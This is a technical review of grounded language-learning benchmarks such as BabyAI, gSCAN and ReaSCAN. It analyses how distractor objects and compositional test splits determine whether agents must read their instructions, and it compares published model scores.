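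The number of training episodes needed also depends heavily on the network. Hui and colleagues repeated the reinforcement-learning experiments, then removed the pooling layers, which merge information from neighbouring cells, from the part of the network that processes the view. Training then took 200,000 episodes instead of 273,000 on GoToRedBall, and 381,000 instead of 1,311,000 on GoToLocal. GoToLocal had needed 4.8 times as many episodes as GoToRedBall and now needed 1.9 times as many, although the instruction was just as necessary as before. Much of the gap that seemed to come from reading the instruction therefore came from how the network processed the view. Pooling may have blurred which colour belonged to which object, which would do more harm when any object can be the target.

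In a second change, Hui and colleagues reduced the perceptual problem more directly by replacing the raw numbers for each cell with learned vectors for type and colour. With 5,000 demonstrations, success rose from 91.3% to 99.3% on GoToRedBall, essentially solving that level, and from 71.6% to 84.2% on GoToLocal. This is better evidence that GoToLocal requires more than telling a red ball from other objects, though the additional requirements could still include recognising the other seventeen descriptions.

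The estimates have other weaknesses. The 2018 figures for demonstrations came from a curve fitted to the results of many training runs, and Hui and colleagues dropped this method because a confident estimate would have taken an infeasible number of runs. The estimates also depend on the teacher, and a level can seem to need fewer demonstrations when a different program provides them. Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, trained their own experts by reinforcement learning instead of using the bot, partly because Lahlou and colleagues had found such experts easier to imitate.

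The success rule also lets an agent visit one object after another until it reaches the right one, so even 99% success doesn't prove that it knew where to go from the start.

The amount of training an agent needs is therefore only indirect evidence of how much it depends on its instruction. A more direct test would be to train an agent on GoToLocal with blank instructions and allow it one attempt per episode. If it scored near 25% in the random rooms described above, that would mean agents need the instruction for most of their success.

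Reading is easier to learn from demonstrations in BabyAI's GoToLocal level than in many robot tasks because the demonstrations are short. Each lasts about five steps, and the instruction in those random rooms resolves about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the target. Reading the instruction can therefore lower the training loss by up to about half a bit per step, almost nine times as much as with eight equally likely targets and fifty-step demonstrations.

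### Later experiments in the same rooms

Mul and colleagues came closer to measuring dependence on language directly. They trained one agent, the Guide, to send short messages to another, the Learner, on six BabyAI levels. Each message consisted of two symbols from a set of three, so there were nine possible messages. They then measured how strongly a message affected the Learner's next action:

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} I_t(m; a)$$

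Here *N* is the number of test frames, and *Iₜ(m; a)* is the mutual information between the message *m* and the Learner's next action *a* in frame *t*. The score, called the causal influence of communication, is zero if changing the message never changes the action probabilities. The messages sped up learning on every level, but their influence tended to fall as training went on. The researchers measured the influence of the Guide's messages and not the original instruction, but the same formula, with instructions as *m*, would measure how much a trained agent's actions depend on its instructions.

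An agent that needs the instruction during training may still not learn what each word means. *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity* withheld six of the eighteen combinations of colour and object type as targets: red ball, green box, blue key, purple ball, grey box and yellow key. It then tested how well models marked the target's location, using an F1 score where 1 is perfect. A FiLM network scored 0.983 on familiar combinations and 0.015 on the withheld ones. A transformer scored 1.000 and 0.799. A third model, which matched each word separately against colours and types and was penalised for unnecessary links between them, scored 0.951 on both.

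The FiLM network must have used the instruction to do so well on familiar targets, yet it almost never found a red ball when the instruction named one, despite having learned "red" and "ball" in other combinations. The training scenes may have contributed. If red balls appeared there only as distractors, the network could learn to ignore them whatever the instruction. The third model also needed only about 900 demonstrations to perform roughly as well as the standard networks did with 45,000. All the models in this comparison saw the whole room, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2018, but they also suggest that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the learner as well as on the level.

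Later agents have solved most of the 19 levels. Hui and colleagues trained their improved agent on a million demonstrations per level and reached at least 99% success on 15 of them, including all six in the table of single-room levels. On BossLevel, which combines every competency, success rose from 77% to 90.4%. In *Think Before You Act*, Mezghani, Bojanowski and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer to write down its next subgoal as it acted. This raised its success on BossLevel from 73.6% to 85.2% but made almost no difference on PutNextLocal, where success was already 99.5%. Much of the remaining difficulty in the harder levels is planning a long sequence of steps.

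### Language models in BabyAI

Recent studies have used BabyAI with large language models, usually by turning the grid into text. *PriorZero* (2026), which trains a single agent on 18 levels, uses a server that describes the view in words and offers high-level actions instead of single moves. A text description removes most of the perceptual difficulty of distractors, because a model that reads "red ball" and "blue box" doesn't have to learn what those objects look like. It still has to pick the one the instruction names.

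*AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports overall BabyAI scores of 94.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 86.7% for GPT-4o. The much smaller open model Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% before further training, and a model of that size trained by reinforcement learning scored 96.7%. On the "go to" tasks, the trained model scored 100% and o3 scored 98.2%. Scores on some other task types change only in steps of 20 points, which suggests that each type had five test episodes, so small differences on them mean little. The "go to" score also combines several levels, and without instruction swaps or a goal-blind comparison it cannot show how much of the success required reading the instructions.

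Malek and colleagues tested seven models, including several from 2026, on a version of BabyAI where the prompt lists every object with its coordinates. They dropped three of the original 19 levels because these sometimes generate impossible tasks, such as one with a green door whose only key is locked behind it. In their Plan task, the model has to write a complete sequence of moves to the target, which is always the red ball. The distractors, which can number up to 180, therefore act only as obstacles.

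In the Decompose task, the model breaks instructions from 16 BabyAI levels into subgoals for a bot to carry out. The bot can add missing steps, such as opening a door on the way, but it does not know the final goal. The model can therefore succeed with the bot's help only if it understands the instruction well enough to pass the goal on.

| Model | Plan | Decompose, with the bot's help | Decompose, without help |
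|---|---|---|---|
| claude-opus-4-6 | 77.2% | 78.9% | 55.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 74.9% | 84.9% | 72.1% |
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 70.9% | 88.6% | 59.9% |
| gpt-5.4 | 31.6% | 84.1% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.8% | 82.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 6.9% | 80.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.1% | 76.0% | 36.1% |

The models differ far more in planning a route than in conveying the goal. Qwen2.5-72B reaches the red ball in only 5% of attempts, but with the bot's help it completes 76% of the varied instructions. Its low Plan score is therefore weak evidence of whether it can identify a target among distractors. Success also depends on how crowded the grid is. With 120 obstacles, claude-opus-4-6 succeeded 48.3% of the time on one grid and 80.0% on a larger one. These scores are for single attempts with each model's default reasoning settings, and Malek and colleagues note that more computation at test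 time might let the models plan longer routes.

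## How gSCAN and ReaSCAN choose their distractors

In gSCAN, the wording of the command determines how many distractors a scene contains, whereas in BabyAI's GoToLocal the experimenter chooses the number. The gSCAN generator starts from a command such as "walk to the red circle", picks a target that fits it, and adds other objects by rules that depend on whether the command describes the target by shape, colour or size. These rules keep the target unique and determine how often an agent would find it by guessing.

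### gSCAN's three cases

gSCAN objects come in three shapes (circle, square and cylinder), four colours and four sizes, so there are 12 combinations of colour and shape. Ruis and colleagues describe three cases.

If the command gives only a shape, as in "the circle", the generator makes one object of each of the two other shapes, with random colours and sizes, and keeps half of them, in this case one. The scene then has two objects.

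If the command gives a colour and a shape, as in "the red circle", the generator makes one object for each of the 11 other colour-shape combinations and again keeps half, rounded down to five. The scene then has six objects, including the target.

If the command includes a size, the generator makes two objects of different sizes for every combination of colour and shape. It keeps six of these 12 pairs, always including the pair that contains the target, so the scene has 12 objects. For "the small red circle", the other red circle is larger than the target. For "the small circle", every other circle must be larger, whatever its colour.

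| Description in the command | Distractors | Objects in the scene | Chance of picking the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the circle" | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| "the red circle" | 5 | 6 | 16.67% |
| "the small red circle" or "the small circle" | 11 | 12 | 8.33% |

The last column matches the chance rates that Ruis and colleagues publish. These rates assume an agent that picks an object at random but understands the rest of the command and carries it out correctly. gSCAN scores by exact match, so the agent has to get every action in the sequence right. It must know whether to walk to the object, push it or pull it, and whether to do so cautiously, hesitantly, while spinning, while zigzagging or in the ordinary way. That makes 15 combinations, although some produce the same actions in some scenes. A policy that never saw the command would therefore usually fail even after picking the right object.

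The chance rates are also a lower bound on what guessing can achieve, because an agent that learned how the generator places objects might do slightly better. The generator works through every direction and distance from the agent to the target but presumably puts the distractors wherever there is room, so some positions are slightly more likely than others to hold the target.

### What each word is worth

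The 12 objects in a "small red circle" scene include exactly two red circles. Colour and shape together narrow the choice to those two, which provides log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information. Size then distinguishes between them, which provides 1 more bit. An agent that ignores the size word and picks either red circle at random still succeeds half the time.

Ruis and colleagues saw this in a test that asked for a small circle of a size that had never been the "small" one in training. When the command also named the colour, their baseline model succeeded 53% of the time, about what it would score by finding the two circles of that colour and picking one at random.

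How much the other words help depends on which pairs the generator keeps. If it draws the five other pairs uniformly from the 11 available, we can calculate how well an agent would do using only some of the words. In the table, "small" means the smaller object of a pair.

| Words the agent uses | Objects left, on average | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8% |
| "small" | 6 | 17% |
| "circle" | 4.7 | 24% |
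| "red" | 3.8 | 30% |
| "small" and "circle" | 2.4 | 48% |
| "red" and "circle" | 2 | 50% |
| "small" and "red" | 1.9 | 61% |
| All three | 1 | 100% |

Leaving out any one word reduces the agent's number of successes by about 40% to 50%. But only the size word is needed in every scene, because the generator always includes a second red circle. In 12% of scenes there is no circle of another colour, so the agent doesn't need "red". In 27% there is no red object of another shape, so it doesn't need "circle". The same percentages apply to "the red circle", where the generator draws five single objects instead of five pairs.

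The size word matters more when the command gives no colour. For "the small circle", the scene may contain two to eight circles, and an agent that ignores "small" finds the right one about 24% of the time.

If every description and every target it could refer to occur equally often, these figures imply that about 60% of commands contain a size word and that picking objects at random succeeds 18% of the time. An agent that ignored size but understood everything else would score about 62%. The baseline's 97.7% on ordinary test examples, which contain no new combinations, is therefore good evidence that it uses size words in familiar cases. Its 50-50 guessing occurred only when a command called a familiar circle "small" for the first time.

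### Three objections to the generator

*ReaSCAN* (2021), which introduced a successor to gSCAN, argues that gSCAN doesn't require compositional interpretation: an agent can succeed without working out how the parts of a command fit together. It objects that the number of distractors depends on the length of the description, that changing most distractors wouldn't change the right answer, and that word order is irrelevant.

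An agent can infer the form of the command from the number of objects. Two objects mean that the description will contain only a shape, and 12 mean that it will contain a size. This doesn't reveal which object is the target, so the chance rates don't change. The more serious problem is that if a model does worse on "the small red circle" than on "the circle", the experimenter can't tell whether the cause is the two extra words or the ten extra objects.

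A good test for distractors is whether an agent could ignore part of the command and still be right. By that standard, gSCAN's distractors are better than they seem from the complaint that most of them could be different. In a "small red circle" scene, the other circles and the other red objects usually make colour and shape necessary, though only by chance. The generator could replace the ten objects that aren't red circles with almost anything and keep the same target, but this is true of any scene with a unique target, including ReaSCAN's, since changing a distractor matters only if it creates a second target.

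Word order doesn't matter in gSCAN because no two commands use the same words in a different order to mean different things. "Red", "small" and "circle" identify the same object in any order, so an agent could ignore word order and still score 100%.

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, show how little machinery this takes. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and one attention head to find an object from its colour and shape on a six-by-six grid. It found the target every time, including for combinations it had not met in training. They then worked out how it did so. The score of cell *i* is approximately

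$$L_i \approx 2 + \sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{i,j}\, s_j$$

where *C* is the set of words in the command, *α* is how much attention the cell pays to a word, and *s* is how much that word can add to the score. The product is large when the word matches the object in the cell and small otherwise. If the command is "red cylinder", a red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none. The model picks the cell with the highest total, and the total is the same in any word order.

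One layer was also enough when the command included a size, but the model needed two when the command described the target by its relation to another object, such as having the same colour. Sikarwar and colleagues suggest that each layer finds one of the two objects. An agent can't solve such a command just by counting matching words, because it has to know which words describe which object.

### ReaSCAN's four kinds of distractor

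ReaSCAN keeps gSCAN's grid and actions but adds relative clauses to the commands. A command may have no relative clauses, one ("the blue circle that is in the same row as the small green square") or two. The clauses use six relations: same row, same column, same colour, same shape, same size, and inside of. For the last relation, ReaSCAN adds a new kind of object, a box that covers several cells and can contain other objects. A description can also use the word "object", which fits any shape.

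The generator adds four kinds of distractor for commands such as "walk to the green circle that is in the same row as a blue square".

*Attribute-based* distractors change one property of one object in the description. If the command describes a green circle in the same row as a blue square, the generator might add a yellow circle in the same row as a blue square, which would mislead an agent that missed the word "green".

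*Isomorphism-based* distractors keep the structure of the command but swap words between its parts. Here, the distractor could be a blue circle in the same row as a green square. An agent that ignores word order cannot tell this pair from the right one, because both pairs match the same words.

*Relation-based* distractors match the target's description but not the relative clause that follows it. For example, a green circle with no blue square in its row would mislead an agent that ignored the words after "green circle".

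*Random* distractors fill the scene with other objects. They may compete with the target, but only by accident.

The first three kinds are competing distractors because an agent that misread a particular part of the command would mistake each of them for the target. gSCAN guarantees only one distractor of this kind, the object of a different size.

In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) generated about 260,000 harder examples because their transformer had almost solved the gSCAN tests that depend on finding the target. The new examples use descriptions such as "a blue square next to a red circle". The distractors have the same size, colour and shape as the target, so only the spatial relation distinguishes it from them. For "next to", the generator keeps every distractor away from the red circle named in the command. For a direction such as "north of", a distractor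 may use the same red circle as its reference point, as long as it is on a different side.

This makes the relation necessary but can make other words redundant. If the generator gives a distractor no reference object of its own, an agent could choose the blue square that has something beside it, without checking that the neighbour is a red circle. An agent could also find the red circle and go to whatever is next to it, ignoring "blue square", unless another object is also next to the circle. Both shortcuts are reasons to use several kinds of distractor, as ReaSCAN does.

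### One scene in detail

*Reason SCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021), the online guide to the ReaSCAN dataset, includes the full data for one test example. The command is to push a big green object that is inside a red box and in the same row as a blue cylinder. The grid has six rows and six columns, both numbered from 0, with row 0 at the top. A box's position is its top-left corner, and both boxes here are three cells wide and three high.

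| Object | Row, column | Part in the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Green cylinder, size 4 | 3, 1 | The target |
| Red box | 2, 0 | Contains the target |
| Blue cylinder | 3, 0 | Shares the target's row |
| Green circle, size 4 | 0, 4 | Fits the row clause but not the box clause |
| Blue cylinder | 0, 0 | Shares that green circle's row |
| Green cylinder, size 4 | 2, 3 | Fits the box clause but not the row clause |
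| Red box | 1, 1 | Contains that green cylinder |
| Green circle, size 1 | 4, 4 | Probably there to give "big" something to compare with |
| Red cylinder | 5, 5 | Random |
| Yellow circle | 3, 4 | Random |
| Blue square | 3, 5 | Random |
| Blue circle | 1, 0 | Random |
| Red cylinder | 2, 5 | Random |

Of the 13 objects, four are green and three of those are big. An agent that used only "big green object" would have to guess among those three and would succeed a third of the time. Adding the row clause would rule out the green cylinder in row 2, and adding the box clause instead would rule out the green circle in row 0. Either clause alone leaves two candidates and a success rate of one half, so the agent needs both to be sure. It then has to walk two cells left and two cells up, and push the target cylinder to the top wall.

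The same scene tests other words much less well. Only one object is both inside a red box and in the same row as a blue cylinder other than itself, so an agent could ignore "big green". It could also ignore "red", because both boxes are red. It needs "blue" only because one of the random red cylinders happened to land in row 2, the same row as a competing green cylinder that is inside a box. An agent that accepted a cylinder of any colour would therefore have two candidates.

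According to the data's labels, this scene has relation-based and random distractors but no attribute-based or isomorphism-based ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ReaSCAN cannot include every distractor needed to make each part of a command necessary. Limited space is probably one reason. This command mentions three objects, and ruling out a partial reading can take two more objects for each clause, as it does here. ReaSCAN's example script allows at most 13 objects in a scene.

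Adding objects at random can also create a second target. If the red cylinder in row 2 were blue, the green cylinder in that row would meet both clauses, and the command would have two right answers. To prevent this, ReaSCAN's generator turns the scene into a graph, with objects as nodes and the relations between them as edges. It also turns the command into a small graph, in which a big green object is joined to a red box by "inside of" and to a blue cylinder by "same row". It then searches the scene graph for every match to the command graph.

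In this example it fits twice, because the target's cell lies inside both boxes. Both matches have the same green cylinder as the target, so the command is still unambiguous. The check therefore has to confirm that only one target is possible, even if the whole command can be matched in more than one way.

### Competing and random distractors compared

*ReaSCAN* includes a controlled comparison of the two ways of filling a scene, using two datasets in which every command has two relative clauses. One dataset has competing distractors like those above, and the other has only random ones. Each has its own training and test examples. The table gives the share of test examples that each of two models got exactly right.

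| Model | Competing distractors | Random distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal LSTM | 52.8% | 89.8% |
| Graph network | 96.9% | 98.0% |

The multimodal LSTM, the baseline from the original gSCAN work, reads the command one word at a time and processes the grid with a convolutional network, which combines information from nearby cells better than from distant ones. The graph network, which other researchers designed for gSCAN, passes information directly between objects, guided by the command.

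The kind of distractor changes the LSTM's score by 37 points, although the commands have the same form in both datasets. The example scene suggests why. Without the competing distractors and the small green circle, it would contain only the three objects in the command and the five random ones, and the target would be the only green object. An agent could then succeed by reading only the word "green". With the competing distractors, "green" alone leaves four candidates. The LSTM's score of 89.8% with random distractors is weak evidence that it understands relative clauses, because many of those scenes probably don't require it to.

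The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The LSTM's scores with competing distractors varied widely across training runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points, compared with 0.6 with random distractors. Wu and colleagues also found that some of their other test sets contained examples from the training data. On corrected sets, the LSTM scored 93.8% on commands without clauses, 75.6% with one clause and 67.2% with two. These results seem to come from models trained on all three kinds of command together, so they are not directly comparable with the 52.8%. But even 67.2% is well below the LSTM's score with random distractors.

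The graph network scored 96.9% with competing distractors, only about one point below its 98.0% with random ones. Competing distractors therefore don't make the task impossible, and a model's design can matter more than the choice of distractors. The 96.9% is good evidence that the network uses the clauses, because an agent that ignored them would often pick the wrong object. The 98.0% is much weaker evidence, because a network trained on scenes with random distractors might have learned that it could ignore the clauses. Testing that network on scenes with competing distractors, without further training, would show whether it uses them.

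Most of the difficulty in ReaSCAN is in finding the target. Sikarwar and colleagues tested this with a larger transformer by adding the target's cell number to the command. Its accuracy on ReaSCAN's tests of new combinations rose from an average of 82.2% to 99.9% on every test. Their model is not one of the two in the table, but the result suggests that most of the LSTM's errors probably also came from choosing the wrong object rather than navigating incorrectly.

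The comparison measures how hard the task is with each kind of distractor. It is not an instruction ablation, because both models received the full command in both datasets. The LSTM's lower score also doesn't mean that the command matters more overall in scenes with competing distractors, since a goal-blind policy would do badly in either case. In the example, picking an object at random succeeds one time in 13 with the competing distractors and one time in eight without them. The competing distractors instead change how much of the command an agent needs, from one word to both clauses.

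Competing distractors might help a goal-blind policy guess the target. The generator makes them by copying parts of the command's description, so some combinations of colour and size tend to recur. The example scene contains three green objects of size 4 and three red ones of size 3, and no other combination occurs more than twice. An agent that had learned this pattern could guess among those six objects without seeing the command, and would be right one time in six instead of one time in 13. Training the two models with blank commands on both datasets would measure how well they can guess the target from the scene alone.

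Changing only the instruction would test the trained models more directly. In the example scene, the experimenter could leave every object in place, change the command to "push the small green circle", and see whether the agent goes to row 4, column 4.

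## Compositional test splits and the distractors they need

A compositional split tests whether a model that knows the words "yellow" and "square" can find a yellow square the first time it is asked for one, as a person can. The experimenter removes "yellow square" from the training commands, keeps commands for yellow circles and blue squares, and asks for a yellow square at test time.

Whether finding a yellow square tests composition depends on the other objects in the scene. If the target is the only yellow object or the only square, an agent can find it by that property alone. The agent has to combine the two words only if the scene also contains a yellow object of another shape and a square of another colour.

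In gSCAN's yellow-square split, only 62.7% of test examples meet this condition, according to a count in *ReaSCAN*. Colour alone is enough to find the target in 25.2% of examples, shape alone in 10.6%, and either one in 1.4%. If the generator picks distractors at random, as described earlier, an agent should need both words in 61.9% of scenes, which nearly matches the count. The weakness therefore comes from filling scenes at random, and a generator that always added the two competing distractors would not have it.

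As with the small red circle earlier, an agent could score quite well on this split using only one of the two words. It would succeed about 61% of the time using only the colour and about 48% using only the shape. Although picking an object at random succeeds at most 17% of the time, a score is good evidence that the agent combines the words only if it is well above 61%.

For gSCAN's red-square split, *ReaSCAN* gives a similar figure of 62.5%. This probably covers only the commands that name the colour, because the others in the split refer to the target only as "the square" or "the small square". In the training data, half of the commands about blue squares name the colour. If the same holds for red squares, an agent needs both words in only about 31% of the whole split. These counts show that the scenes often allow statistical shortcuts, although *Syntax-Guided Transformers* (2023) describes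 gSCAN's splits as ensuring that models do not learn them.

### gSCAN's nine splits

The table lists each split with the original LSTM baseline's score, averaged over three training runs. Splits A to H share one training set of about 368,000 examples, and split I has its own.

| Split | What the training data leave out | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing (ordinary test examples) | 97.7% |
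| B | Commands that call a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0% |
| C | Red squares as targets | 23.5% |
| D | Targets south-west of the agent | 0.0% |
| E | Circles of size 2 as "the small circle" | 35.0% |
| F | Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5% |
| G | All but one example of "cautiously" | 0.0% |
| H | "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7% |
| I | Action sequences of more than 15 steps | 2.1% |

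Splits B, C and E depend on picking the right object. The others mostly test whether the model can produce the right actions once it has identified the target. In F, for example, the model has learned that pulling a square of size 3 takes two actions per cell, and has to infer that pushing one does too. It usually succeeds. But it learns very little about "cautiously", scoring 4.6% even after 50 examples.

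### Yellow squares, red squares and small circles

In split B, yellow squares are the target in 16,725 training examples, but the command always calls them "the square", "the small square" or "the big square". The baseline averages 55.0% over three runs, which is lower than the 61% that an agent could get by using the colour word and ignoring the shape word, so the average is no evidence that the baseline combined the two words. The standard deviation over the three runs is 39 points, so some runs did far better than others on the same training data.

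Split C is harder because the model has never had a red square as its target, although it has seen many in the background. Ruis and colleagues break the score down by the wording of the command:

| Description in the command | Picking any object at random | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "the red square" | 16.7% | 8.5% |
| "the small red square" | 8.3% | 13.1% |
| "the big red square" | 8.3% | 11.0% |
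| "the small square" | 8.3% | 27.1% |
| "the big square" | 8.3% | 23.0% |
| "the square" | 50.0% | 52.9% |

The 8.5% for "the red square" is about half of what random picking would achieve, and it hardly varied between runs. A model that understood either word would have done much better. The baseline seems to have learned to avoid red squares, because in training they were always distractors and choosing one was always a mistake.

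An example in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN with Language Conditioned Embedding* (Gao, Huang and Mooney, 2020) fits this explanation. When the target was a small red square, the baseline attended to two small blue squares and walked to one of them. Blue squares had often been targets in training. Gao, Huang and Mooney call this a common mistake when the scene contains similar objects that the model has seen as targets.

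Ruis and colleagues also tried GECA, a data augmentation method that makes new training examples by swapping fragments between existing ones. It produced almost 84,000 examples with a red square as the target, though none of the commands used the word "red" for it. The score rose to 78.8% on split C and to 98.0% on the phrase "the red square". So once red squares had been targets in training, the model could find them from a combination of words it hadn't seen. But GECA scored only 34.9% on split B, where yellow squares were already targets in the original training data, so training with an object as a target isn't always enough.

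In split E, the target is a circle of size 2 that is smaller than the other circles in the scene. Training commands refer to circles of size 2 as "the big circle" or "the green circle", but never as "the small circle". The model scores 35.0% overall, but reaches the 53% mentioned earlier when the command also names the colour, as if it found the two circles of that colour and chose one at random.

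There is another possible explanation for the 53%. The other circle has size 3 or 4. In training, circles of size 3 were sometimes "the small circle", but circles of size 4 never were. A model that had memorised this might always wrongly choose a circle of size 3 over the target and always correctly choose the target over a circle of size 4, so it would also succeed about half the time. Separate scores for the two sizes would show which explanation is right, but in neither case has the model learned that "small" is relative.

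### Choosing the wrong object or walking badly

Exact match scores an episode as a failure whether the model picks the wrong object or finds the right one and makes a mistake on the way. To separate these errors, Ruis and colleagues checked which grid cell received most of the model's attention. On ordinary test examples, it was the target's cell in 94% of episodes. It was the target's cell in only 0.08% of the failures in split B and 4% of those in split E, so in these failures the model's attention was almost always on the wrong object.

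The figure for failures in split C, 47%, is harder to interpret. Ruis and colleagues count it as a clear failure to identify the target. Sikarwar and colleagues object that the model was attending to the right object in almost half of these errors. But attention is only an indirect measure of choice, since a model can attend to one object and still go elsewhere.

In split D, the model attends to the right cell but can't navigate to it. It typically walks all the way west and then fails to turn south. It ends in the target's row or column 63% of the time and never produces the whole sequence correctly.

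A more direct method is to tell the model where the target is. When Sikarwar and colleagues did this with their own transformer, it still scored 0% on D and G and 23.4% on H. These splits are therefore hard because of the actions they require, and better distractors wouldn't make them better tests of language. The model scored at least 99.9% on B, C and E with the same help, but this isn't very informative because it had already scored at least 99.8% without help.

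### ReaSCAN's splits

ReaSCAN repeats the yellow-square and red-square tests with more careful scenes. *ReaSCAN* says that scenes in the yellow-square split are guaranteed to contain both yellow objects of other shapes and squares of other colours. This requires attribute-based distractors, which the paper reports are present in only about 60% of scenes for commands with two clauses. The guarantee can therefore hold only if scenes were further selected for this split, or if other distractors happen to supply the missing objects.

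The table shows scores for the LSTM and Gao and colleagues' graph network, both described earlier. It also includes two transformers, one by Qiu and colleagues (2021) and one by Sikarwar and colleagues (2022).

| Split | What is new at test time | LSTM | Graph network | Transformer, 2021 | Transformer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
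| A2 | Red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% | 58.9% | 93.1% |
| A3 | The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 98.9% |
| B1 | A small red circle and a big blue square together | 52.2% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 93.9% |
| B2 | "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.4% | 52.8% | 59.3% | 86.0% |
| C1 | A third clause, joined by "and" | 49.7% | 57.0% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| C2 | A clause within a clause | 25.7% | 22.1% | 25.5% | 27.3% |

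The LSTM scored 79.0% on ordinary test examples and the graph network scored 99.0%, though the LSTM's score is probably a few points too high because of the overlap with training data mentioned earlier.

The graph network scores 92.3% on A1 but only 42.1% on A2, although both splits test a familiar colour and shape in a new combination. The difference is in the training scenes. A1 removes the phrase "yellow square" from the training commands, but yellow squares can still be targets under other descriptions. In A2, red squares are never targets during training, but they appear as background objects in 266,164 examples, which gives the model a great deal of evidence that a red square is never the right answer.

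Sikarwar and colleagues tested this explanation on the small object-finding task they built for their one-layer transformer. They held out two combinations. Green squares still appeared in the training scenes as distractors, while red circles did not appear at all. The model found red circles every time but had trouble with green squares, even though only the red circles were entirely new to it. When they removed about three-quarters of the green-square distractors from training, the model found every green square too.

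They then applied the same idea to ReaSCAN. A transformer trained on 200,000 examples without red squares did better on A2 than one trained on the full set, which is more than twice as large. This is strong evidence that much of A2's difficulty comes from models learning to ignore red squares. The same tendency would explain the baseline's below-chance score for "the red square" in gSCAN, and perhaps why the FiLM network in BabyAI almost never found a red ball.

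The test scenes in a compositional split need competing distractors so that the agent has to use both words. But if the held-out object is always a distractor in training, the split also measures whether the model can overcome what it has learned about that object. To test the combination of words alone, an experimenter can leave the object out of training or make it the target under other descriptions, as in A1.

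Two of the other ReaSCAN splits also measure something besides composition. When an object lies in the top-left corner of a box, the dataset adds the numbers that encode the object to those that encode the box, so a model can't tell which colour or size belongs to which. Sikarwar and colleagues encoded the box separately, and their transformer's score on B2 rose from 72.7% to 86.0%, so part of the difficulty was missing information.

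C2 tests commands with one "that is" clause inside another, but its training commands never contain this structure. A test command might ask for the red square "that is in the same row as the blue cylinder that is ...". The last clause describes the cylinder, but it would describe the square if "and" replaced the second "that is". A model therefore can't learn this difference from the training commands.

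Sikarwar and colleagues showed that their transformer treats the second "that is" in a command as if it were "and". Replacing one with the other left its answer unchanged in 93% of C2 examples. When they added commands with one clause nested inside another to the training set, the model scored 85.6% on commands with a further level of nesting. The scores of 22% to 27% on the original split are therefore poor evidence that these models can't handle nested clauses.

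### Lifting, putting and finding in a room

Hill and colleagues tested composition with reinforcement-learning agents that see pixels instead of a symbolic map. Some of their tests pair a familiar verb with a familiar noun in a new combination. In a simulated 3D room with two objects, an agent learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When asked to lift the others, it succeeded almost every time.

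With a second object in the room, the agent needs the noun to know which object to act on. The scoring rules make the verb necessary too. To find a helicopter, the agent has to approach it and keep looking at it without lifting it, while to lift one it has to hold it more than half a metre up for two seconds. A scene that tests a combination of verb and noun therefore needs a competing action as well as a competing object.

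In the putting task, the room contained three small objects, a bed and a tray. The agent had learned to lift all the small objects but had practised putting only some of them on the bed or the tray. With the rest, it chose the right object and destination more than 90% of the time. A policy that ignored the instruction would be choosing among six combinations, so this is good evidence that the agent used both nouns.

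The colour-shape task is closer to the yellow-square split. The agent faces two objects and hears a command such as "find a red ball", which names a combination that never occurred in training. The wrong object shares either its colour or its shape with the target, so one word is enough in any single episode. The agent needs only "ball" if the wrong object is a red box, and only "red" if it is a blue ball. Hill and colleagues conclude that the agent needs both words, which is true only over many episodes.

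An agent that understood only the colour word would always succeed when the objects differed in colour and half the time when they didn't. If the two kinds of episode were equally common, it would score 75%, so the baseline should be 75% rather than the 50% expected from random choice. A third object would remove this shortcut, because in a room with a red ball, a red box and a blue ball, the agent needs both words every time.

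The same task can give different results in different worlds. The table shows average success for five agents in each condition.

| Task and environment | Training combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape, 2D grid | 99% | 91% |
| Colour and shape, 3D room | 98% | 97% |
| Putting, 2D grid seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Putting, 2D grid centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Putting, 3D room | 99% | 63% |

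This version of the putting task used only ten objects, and the agents practised putting with three of them, which probably explains why the score in the 3D room is so much lower than in the first experiment. The difference between 2D and 3D on the colour-shape task could be due to chance. The difference on the putting task is too large to be chance, but most of it disappears when the grid moves with the agent, as the view does in the 3D room. The agent then always appears in the same place in its own view, which probably makes it easier to reuse what it has learned. Since the commands and the logic of the task stayed the same, a low score on new combinations need not mean that an agent has failed to understand how words combine.

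Hill and colleagues also compared an agent with a classifier of nearly the same design, which saw one still image of the two objects and had to answer "left" or "right". The agent found every new combination of colour and shape, while the classifier scored 80%. That is far above chance (50%), but not much above the 75% it could get by using only one word.

The number of words in training matters too. In another test, again with two objects in the room, the agent had to find the object that was *not* the one named. After training on negated commands for only six objects, it succeeded 40% of the time with new ones. It therefore chose the named object more often than the other one, which shows that it was acting on the noun and ignoring "not". After training on 100 objects, it succeeded 78% of the time.

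### Composition or a convenient architecture

On gSCAN, later models have almost closed the gap on the splits that depend on finding the target. The transformer by Qiu and colleagues has two streams, one for the command and one for the grid. Cross-modal attention in its encoder lets words and grid cells draw on information from each other. The fourth column of scores gives the model's results without cross-modal attention.

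| Split | LSTM | Graph network | Transformer, 2021 | Without cross-modal attention | Transformer, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 97.7% | 98.6% | 99.95% | 96.7% | 99.9% |
| B (yellow squares) | 55.0% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 31.4% | 99.9% |
| C (red squares) | 23.5% | 80.3% | 99.3% | 32.4% | 99.9% |
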